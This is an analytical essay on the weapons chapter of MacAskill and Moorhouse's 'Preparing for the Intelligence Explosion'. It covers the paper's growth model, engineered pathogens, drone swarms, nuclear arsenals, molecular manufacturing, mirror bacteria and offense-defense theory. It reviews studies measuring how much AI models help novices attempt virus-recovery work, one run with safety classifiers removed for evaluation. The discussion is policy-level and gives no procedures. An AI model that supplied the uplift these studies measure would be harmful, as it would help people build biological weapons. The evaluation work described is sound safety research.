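# New weapons of mass destruction in Forethought's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

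## The paper and its case for a century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. Forethought, the nonprofit research organization where they work, published it on 11 March 2025. It is about what happens once AI can do scientific and technical research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such AI would probably produce a century's worth of new technology in a decade or less, and that institutions built for a slower world would have to cope with the results, including new weapons, at the same pace.

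In a post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse called it the high-level agenda for the work Forethought was likely to do. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, that he had changed his view of AI timelines and now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to solve them, meaning an AI that is far more capable than any human and acts as its developers or users intend. They are responding to a view common among people who also expect human-level AI soon, that everything depends on building such a system because it would then solve the remaining problems.

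In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", an *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid and sustained rise in the combined capabilities of AI systems. If those systems do research, technological progress also speeds up, and a large, sustained speed-up is a *technology explosion*. An *industrial explosion* is rapid, self-sustaining growth of physical production, which becomes possible once robots and AI replace most human labor and factories can build the robots that build more factories. A *grand challenge* is a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from immediate painless human extinction to a civilization of perfectly moral people working together. This threshold is lower than the one for "existential risk". For example, a technology that let a totalitarian regime permanently seize one percent of all resources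 would meet it.

The abstract lists "new weapons of mass destruction" first among its grand challenges. The phrase does not appear in the body, where the relevant section is called "Highly destructive technologies", one of ten headings that run from AI takeover to "unknown unknowns". This broader wording fits better because the section covers bioweapons, drone swarms, nuclear arsenals and molecule-by-molecule manufacturing, as well as the damage that peaceful industry could do if it grew large enough.

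To illustrate the speed they have in mind, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The acceleration causes trouble because some things don't speed up. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course and nobody would notice. If only technology sped up tenfold, it would be like living through a normal century in which everyone was awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

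### How much research the century needs

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" bases its argument for the speed-up on *research effort*, the amount of research-relevant thinking done, measured in equivalent human researchers. AI reaches *parity* when it contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. The authors think this is likely within two decades.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two trends as evidence that AI effort would keep growing after that. The computing power available for running AI models has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability has been falling about tenfold a year, so the "AI population" can grow 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows about 4 percent a year. They describe the gap as more than 500-fold, which they get by comparing percentages (2,400 against 4). Comparing doubling times,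 under three months against about eighteen years, gives a gap nearer 80-fold. The comparison also counts every improvement in computers as growth in AI effort, but doesn't count the benefit human researchers get from better computers. The two trends are also not independent, because investors have less reason to pay for more chips if better algorithms stop coming.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" sets out two scenarios for the decade after parity and bases its argument on the slower one, not on the 25-fold rate.

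| Growth in the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x a year (1,000x in total) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x a year (10,000x) | 5x a year (10^7) |
| Computing power for running models | 2x a year (1,000x) | 2.5x a year (10,000x) |
| AI research effort | 5x a year (10^7) | 25x a year (10^14) |

The aggressive scenario assumes a software feedback loop, in which each AI improves the software of the next. The authors give such a loop roughly even odds of producing accelerating progress, based on evidence from a few narrow kinds of software. The conservative scenario does not assume such a loop.

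To turn research effort into technology, they borrow an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which economists track through productivity, *S* is research effort, and the constant *α* sets the scale. The exponent *λ* accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles progress. At the paper's value of 0.75, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. The exponent *β* accounts for "fishing out", the tendency of easy discoveries to come first. At 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth from a fixed research effort to about a fifth of its previous level. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy since 1930.

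With these numbers, research effort growing 4 percent a year yields technology growing 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). Over a century, that raises the technology level about three and a half times, and the model means only this by "a century of progress". To fit it into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5 percent a year. Reaching that rate takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is ten. To sustain it, effort then has to grow 40 percent a year instead of 4, because new ideas become harder to find ten times as fast. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of roughly 620 times.

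That is the source of the paper's "600 or more", which assumes the jump in effort happens overnight. If effort rises smoothly instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it must about double every year, which makes a thousandfold increase over the decade. Their figure fits a calculation in whole-year steps, while solving the same equation in continuous time gives about 2,700-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse translate that into a fiftyfold rise in technology, or more than three hundred years of ordinary progress. In continuous time, it comes to about thirty-threefold and 280 years, which is still well above the target of a century's progress in a decade.

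"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" misstates its conservative estimate of growth in AI research capability. When it sums up, it gives the figure as "ten billion-fold", but its own table has ten million (10,000 × 1,000). The upper figure, a hundred trillion, matches the table. The error appears in both the web version and the PDF. It matters a little, because by then the paper has raised the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments. Ten million exceeds that requirement by a factor of a thousand, rather than the factor of a million that ten billion would imply.

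A footnote on efficiency could reduce the margin further. The main text treats a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, but by the calculation in the supporting footnote, doubling the number takes a *fourfold* gain in training efficiency. On the footnote's rule, the conservative scenario gives about 10^5, ten times the requirement, so the "orders of magnitude" to spare shrink to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse can partly answer this, because they count only more researchers and leave out smarter ones.

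### Experiments

The argument so far covers only the thinking involved in research. Research also needs equipment, people to handle it and time for experiments to run, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs will increasingly hold progress back. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and high-energy physics and drug development least.

In its main adjustment, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" splits research effort into cognitive and physical inputs, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 based on labor's share of American research spending. If physical inputs do not grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive effort must be 3.73 times larger to compensate, and its subsequent growth about 43 percent faster. Together, these amount to about a 7,400-fold increase in cognitive effort over the decade, close to the 10,000-fold increase the paper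 adopts. But the result depends heavily on using a Cobb-Douglas equation, in which enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. The equation cannot represent a project that needs a test result to proceed, however much thinking is available.

Another footnote, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, addresses the difficulty more directly. AI researchers might first take on the tasks that many can do in parallel, so that as their numbers grow, the remaining work increasingly consists of experiments that must happen one after another. Trammell's model replaces the power of *S* with the logarithm of *S*, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, about thirteen times the present rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear"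 on this model, especially since it omits the fishing-out effect.

The case for a century of technology in a decade is weaker than "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" suggests. Growth reaches 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade, when all the extra effort is in place. Averaged over the ten years, growth is about seven times the present rate, which gives about seventy years of progress rather than a hundred.

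Existing data can hardly settle which curve is right, because the two agree about the effect of a few more researchers today and differ only far outside experience. By Bloom's measure, research effort has grown about twentyfold since 1930. The paper applies an exponent from that period to a ten-million-fold increase, where the power law multiplies the pace of discovery by about 178,000 before accounting for fishing out, and the logarithm multiplies it by thirteen. This extrapolation, made in a footnote, seems to be the weakest step in the argument.

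The authors' confidence rests mostly on arguments outside their equations. AI thinking would cost almost nothing, so it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and extracting every result from the data. AI could reanalyse old data and, in fields such as synthetic biology, materials science and robotics, replace some experiments with simulations. Individual systems could train for the equivalent of a million years in one branch of mathematics, or master many sciences at once. Investment in laboratories would also rise sharply, with people running the extra experiments at first and robots later.

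Robots would drive the industrial explosion. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives the example of a $100,000 humanoid that works round the clock, does five times the hours of a worker on $50,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in under six months. The paper suggests that industrial output could eventually double every few years or even months, though growth would probably start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first capable machines. If this is right, the shortage of physical inputs would be temporary, but it would still be a constraint at the beginning, when the world has had the least time to prepare.

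### From fast research to fast weapons

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also replies that overall progress is an average, so the slowest fields do not hold it back. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, the world might still see a century of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology moved fast enough. This is a fair defense of the headline claim, although the paper notes that a sector whose productivity rises sharply can shrink as a share of the economy and so count for less in the total.

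A century of technological progress in a decade would not by itself imply new weapons, because advances in mathematics and software could satisfy the definition without changing any arsenal. Predicting new weapons requires showing that the particular fields behind them would speed up, and most of those fields depend on building things and testing them. The claim that simulations could replace experiments in synthetic biology and robotics therefore matters more to the weapons argument than the whole growth model does. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" cites two papers to support this claim for robotics and none for synthetic biology.

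AI's record so far fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation of uneven progress. By late 2026 it had made very fast gains in mathematics and software, where a computer can check a proof or test a program without physical experiments. It is much less clear how far such gains carry over to the laboratory. The paper's best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. They add that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and that experiments still reveal other properties essential to how drugs work. Those experiments therefore remain a bottleneck.

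The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point about bottlenecks in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He disputes a stronger thesis than the paper's conservative scenario: that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth this thesis assumes: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single obstacle can hold up a whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. To illustrate the danger of extrapolation, he cites a 1960 model in which world population reaches infinity in 2026.

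MacAskill and Moorhouse already account for some of Thorstad's points. He cites the fall in new American drugs per billion dollars of research, from over forty in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s, but *β* is meant to capture that sort of decline. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding. This counts against reaching parity soon, but it has less force after parity because the conservative scenario needs more AI researchers, not cleverer ones.

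Thorstad points out that bottlenecks limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the last tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster, which is the speed-up the paper needs. Research as a whole can partly avoid this limit because a thousand projects can wait for their experiments at the same time, so discoveries per year can multiply even if each one takes as long as before. This doesn't help with a single weapon, whose designers have to get from idea to tested device in sequence. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time today and cannot be shortened, that program will never run more than five times faster.

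Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a different constraint. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but argue that the pace of societal change will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. They attribute the prediction of a compressed century to AI company chiefs and call it "technological determinism". Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, recounts one of their examples, from medicine, in which AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so trial design is what needs work.

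MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions will stay slow, and their alarm depends on it. But Kapoor and colleagues think this slowness will hold back the technology's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think the technology will arrive anyway and go ungoverned. Kapoor's side has the stronger argument for most inventions, because a drug or a machine tool changes little until millions of people and firms have adopted it. Armies are also slow to buy new technology, but weapons are an exception because they don't have to spread through society to do harm, and for some of them a single user would be enough.

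## The weapons the paper names

### Engineered pathogens

A pathogen spreads by itself after release, so it is the clearest case of a weapon that needs only one user. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population. They think a synthetic pathogen could be worse, and that a single release could kill most people on Earth without substantial defenses prepared in advance. They also expect a technology explosion to make gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, cheaper and to reduce the expertise and resources an attacker needs, so more people could make such a pathogen.

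The claim about deadliness depends on new knowledge, and the paper offers little evidence for it. Its only citation for a pathogen with near-total lethality is a technical report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms it discusses again under its fourth heading. Researchers have tested part of the claim about access, which depends on cost and skill.

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But test scores don't show how much a model would help somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers call that help "uplift" and usually measure it against what people can do with the internet alone.

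The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, compared with a group using the internet, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes them as almost five times more likely to succeed, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 percent with AI, less than a threefold rise. The institute checked selected protocols in a laboratory, but the figure measures only success at writing them.

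*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose.

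Four people in the AI group finished the three core tasks (5.2 percent), against five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

AI may still have helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial was also too small, because the work was much harder than the team expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence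 against a moderate one.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses this trial alongside a computer-based study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That study had 57 participants and used some of the same models, according to the table of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Models of the same generation therefore improved novices' performance roughly fourfold on computer-based tasks and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory.

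Skeptics of bioterrorism would have predicted something like this. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even well-funded state programs struggled because much of the necessary skill is "tacit knowledge", which people learn by practice and from colleagues and can't easily write down. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed to make a working biological weapon. In the Boston trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. Participants also did not have to find materials, equip a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process, which are among the hardest parts of a real attempt.

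Biosecurity researchers have disputed the skeptics' case. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures, and they think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

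The other criticism is more damaging because it uses the trial's own records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the task where the AI group had seemed to fail for lack of manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) completed the task. Many of the others had failed at a step that needed no manual skill, often because the AI gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

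The 41 percent figure somewhat overstates the novices' ability. People who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, and this was only one of five tasks. Still, the reanalysis changes how the trial should be interpreted. If poor advice was a large part of the obstacle, the result applies to the models of 2025 and is little evidence about later ones.

Laboratory evidence on later models is thin. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether its model was better than a rival's at helping a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Evidence is hard to gather partly because researchers who studied real weapons work could breach national security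 laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they use harmless substitutes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Automation might eventually make the argument about hands-on work irrelevant. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built and stocked the lab and intervened when machines failed, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. AutoDNA is far from a service that would let a beginner make a pathogen, but it is the kind of development MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind.

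The paper's claim about access is better supported than its claim about deadliness. AI already supplies much of the planning, and the remaining barriers seem more likely to delay people than to stop them. But the experiments involved novices repeating known procedures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, since they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. They are probably the group to worry about first.

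### Drone swarms

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that somebody could build such a force quickly and in secret.

The arithmetic behind the hangar image is wrong. A footnote gives each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 centimeters and calls that 16 cubic centimeters, but the product is 32. The footnote's ten billion drones, enough for everyone with some to spare, would therefore take up 320,000 cubic meters instead of 160,000. The example hangar measures 76 × 180 × 19 meters, or about 260,000 cubic meters. Filled from floor to roof without gaps, it would hold about 8.1 billion drones, slightly fewer than the number of people alive. The main text of the web version still contained the claim, unchanged, in late August 2026.

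The error is minor, since a hangar a quarter larger would fix it. The more serious problem is that storage volume was never the hard part.

The paper's example of a bumblebee-sized drone comes from Suhan Kim and colleagues' *Acrobatics at the Insect Scale* (2025), which describes a winged robot that weighs less than a gram, gets its electricity through a wire and can hover for about 17 minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on a 1996 Los Alamos report for the claim that a radio, battery, motors and a lethal payload could fit into the volume of a large beetle. Flight takes a lot of power relative to a drone's weight, and a small battery stores little energy. The Black Hornet, a miniature reconnaissance helicopter that several armies use, carries cameras rather than a weapon. Its third version weighs roughly 33 grams and flies for about 25 minutes.

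With that sort of endurance, a hangar full of drones threatens the surrounding district. To reach everyone on Earth, the attacker would have to move billions of drones undetected to within a few kilometers of their targets, in every country. Each drone would then have to find a person, perhaps in bad weather or with its radio jammed, and closed windows would keep many drones from reaching people indoors.

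Production would be hard to hide too. Making ten billion drones in a year means finishing more than 300 every second. Ukraine, which probably has more experience with cheap military drones than any other country, planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, less than a two-thousandth as many. The world makes more than a billion smartphones a year, so ten billion drones is not an absurd number for an industrial civilization, and it might be easy after an industrial explosion. But phone factories and their suppliers are not secret, and the hangar would hold only the finished drones.

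So the case for drones depends mainly on building enough of them, though batteries and guidance still need some engineering. The case is also much stronger without the hangar example. A swarm that killed a hundred thousand people in one city would be a weapon of mass destruction by any ordinary standard, and it would not need global reach or beetle-sized drones.

### Larger nuclear arsenals

Building more nuclear weapons requires no new knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, first because physicists discovered fission and then because governments mass-produced bombs. They fear another round of mass production. If an industrial explosion made the world's industry a thousand times larger, states could expand their nuclear arsenals by a similar factor.

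An industrial explosion could let governments build far more nuclear weapons, but it isn't obvious that they would. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, although its economy has about tripled. Governments stopped well short of what they could afford because they ran out of useful targets and came to see the weapons as expensive and dangerous to keep. A thousandfold increase would mean some twelve million warheads, and it is hard to say what they would be for. More recently, though, China has been enlarging its arsenal quickly, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Both were the result of political decisions and didn't require an industrial explosion.

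MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that larger arsenals would matter because of nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's weapons, but would be much more likely if arsenals grew by orders of magnitude. They cite one source for the claim about today's arsenals, a 2019 analysis by the think tank Rethink Priorities.

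Some climate scientists strongly disagree. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They estimated that more than five billion people could die, most of them from hunger. But in 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet much. Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled an area with too little to burn. The disagreement is mostly about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. Nobody can test these estimates by experiment, and a 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at nearly every step.

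*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't mention this dispute, but its argument for worrying about growth in arsenals is strongest if the skeptics are right. If Xia and her colleagues are right, existing arsenals could already starve most of humanity, and extra warheads would add comparatively little. Even if the skeptics are right, soot can't increase in proportion to warheads, because a second bomb on a burned city has much less to burn.

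### Atomically precise manufacturing and mirror bacteria

The fourth and most speculative entry is atomically precise manufacturing, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules move randomly in a liquid and react when they happen to collide the right way. Drexler proposed tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules and bond them at chosen points. Enough of these machines, working in sequence, could in principle build almost any stable object, including more such machines, from cheap raw materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse list medicines and computer chips among the benefits, but they worry that the same equipment could produce the other weapons on their list, along with new ones.

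They argue that at least some form of this must be possible because it already exists in nature. In every living cell, a molecular machine called the ribosome makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order given by genetic instructions. Cells also copy themselves. Synthetic biologists are learning to redesign some of these parts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as one route to more general machines.

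The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, attacked the general version in 2001 and debated it with Drexler in 2003. Two of his objections became well known. The "fat fingers" objection was that a machine controlling every atom around a reaction would need many manipulators, which are made of atoms too and would be too bulky to fit. The "sticky fingers" objection was that the atoms would stick to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only the sort of materials that living things are made of.

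Smalley was criticizing a design that Drexler hadn't quite proposed, but his reply about water is a real problem for the argument from biology. The ribosome proves that a machine can assemble one family of chain molecules from about twenty standard parts, but that gives little reason to expect a printer for "almost any stable atomic structure". In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and called for experiments. Drexler argued in 2024 that AI has unblocked progress. AI has certainly made it much easier to design new proteins, which supports the biological route but brings the general-purpose factory little closer.

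The paper presents mirror bacteria as a possible product of such manufacturing, which is odd because synthetic biologists could make them without Drexler's machines. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

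In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells. They concluded that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and might spread through ecosystems without effective checks. They asked researchers not to create such organisms, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe. They thought making one was at least a decade away.

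Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Few people defend building a whole mirror organism, but there is disagreement about how close to one research should be allowed to come. Mirror-image molecules are useful, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to stop that work. A mirror ribosome is a harder case because it would be a good tool for making such molecules but also a large step toward a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against halting mirror-image molecular biology over a danger that remains distant.

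This example fits the paper's worry about speed better than any other on the list. The danger comes from new knowledge, and almost nobody outside a small field had considered it before 2024. The people best able to build the thing noticed the problem early and had perhaps ten years to persuade everyone else. If progress had been ten times faster, they would have had perhaps one year. The laboratory work would probably not speed up that much, because it depends on slow experiments, but even three or four years would be a short time to get every country with a capable laboratory to agree.

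## Why the weapons might be used

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would make people more likely to use destructive weapons as well as more able to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two main reasons why they might be used: the security dilemma and "Thucydides' Trap", a theory about rising and declining powers. It adds that drones may make attack cheaper than defense, and that weapons of mass destruction would help reckless groups to blackmail everybody else. These arguments require only that leaders' incentives change, not that leaders become more aggressive.

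### Cheap attack and costly defense

The *offense-defense balance* is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending. For land wars, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of tanks to beat $1 million of defenses, the defender has the advantage. A technology is *offense-dominant* when attack is much cheaper than defense. Stephen Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, because states then have more to gain by attacking and more reason to fear that a neighbor will attack first.

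MacAskill and Moorhouse write that building and operating a drone swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one, so the spread of drones may favor attackers. They cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), but that article examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more and has no figures for what drones cost.

One of its models covers software flaws that the developer doesn't know about. An attacker can exploit one only if the defender hasn't already found and fixed it. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side searches at random with equal effort. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to exploit is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender misses.

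| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

The two sides are evenly matched in every row. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. It later helps the defender, who by then has missed few of the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. In their example, an army can attack at any of ten points on a border, must outnumber the defenders two to one to break through, and can fit only one unit of troops at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has two units, the attacker fills two points and 1.2 units get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attackers get through.

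Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger drone swarms to help attackers at first, but they think it "plausible but far from certain" that defenders would eventually benefit, if they could fill the air around a target with their own drones. A technology explosion that made drones almost free might therefore end the attacker's advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about protecting a single target, such as a group of warships, and that protecting every town in a country would take far more drones. An attacker could then choose a town that had none.

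The war in Ukraine gives some idea of current costs. Estimates for the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. A modern Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much. But by late 2025 Ukraine was also shooting down Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000 each. Even if it took three to stop one Shahed, the defender would usually spend less than the attacker. Interceptor prices exclude the radars and crews needed to cover every place that might be hit. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers on their airfields, far behind most of Russia's defenses.

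So "much cheaper" was a fair description of defending with missiles, but it was already becoming less accurate when the paper came out. No comparable figures exist for insect-sized drones because nobody has deployed a swarm of them.

Scholars also disagree about whether offense-dominance matters as much as Van Evera thinks. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because states then have to spend heavily on deterrence and the wars that still happen are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. However, a pathogen can do enormous damage even in a short war.

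*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to the failed predictions that the world would run out of oil. High oil prices led companies to find more oil, and damaging attacks similarly give people a reason to pay for defenses. Some writers also cite the lack of a clear long-run trend in war deaths as evidence that the balance rarely changes, although *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The comparison with oil seems right for ordinary weapons, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon that could kill most people on its first use, or for a decade in which new weapons arrived faster than anyone could pay for defenses.

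### Missile defense and the second strike

Defensive weapons can also make war more likely by creating a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and so provoke them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of missile defense. Nuclear-armed states deter one another through *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state with a truly effective missile defense could attack first without fearing retaliation, even if its attack missed some of the enemy's weapons.

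Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 900. The other 100 could still destroy the attacker's main cities. A defense that stopped 90 percent of them would let ten through, which no sane government would accept. At 99 percent, one would get through on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance that none did. The defense therefore has to be almost perfect, but only against the weapons that survive the first attack.

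MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly worried about the leading power. If it expected its rivals to build missile defenses like its own, it might feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage. A rival without a defense might consider attacking while its missiles could still get through. But the leading power would still have nuclear weapons, so a rival that attacked to avoid becoming vulnerable could be destroyed immediately. The rival has safer options, such as building more missiles, adding decoys or finding routes the defense doesn't cover.

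This is roughly what happened during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. When President Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield in 1983, Soviet leaders protested and studied countermeasures but did not attack. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Russia later announced new weapons designed to get around American defenses. In May 2025 President Trump presented plans for another shield, the Golden Dome, at a stated cost of $175 billion, and China and Russia called it destabilizing.

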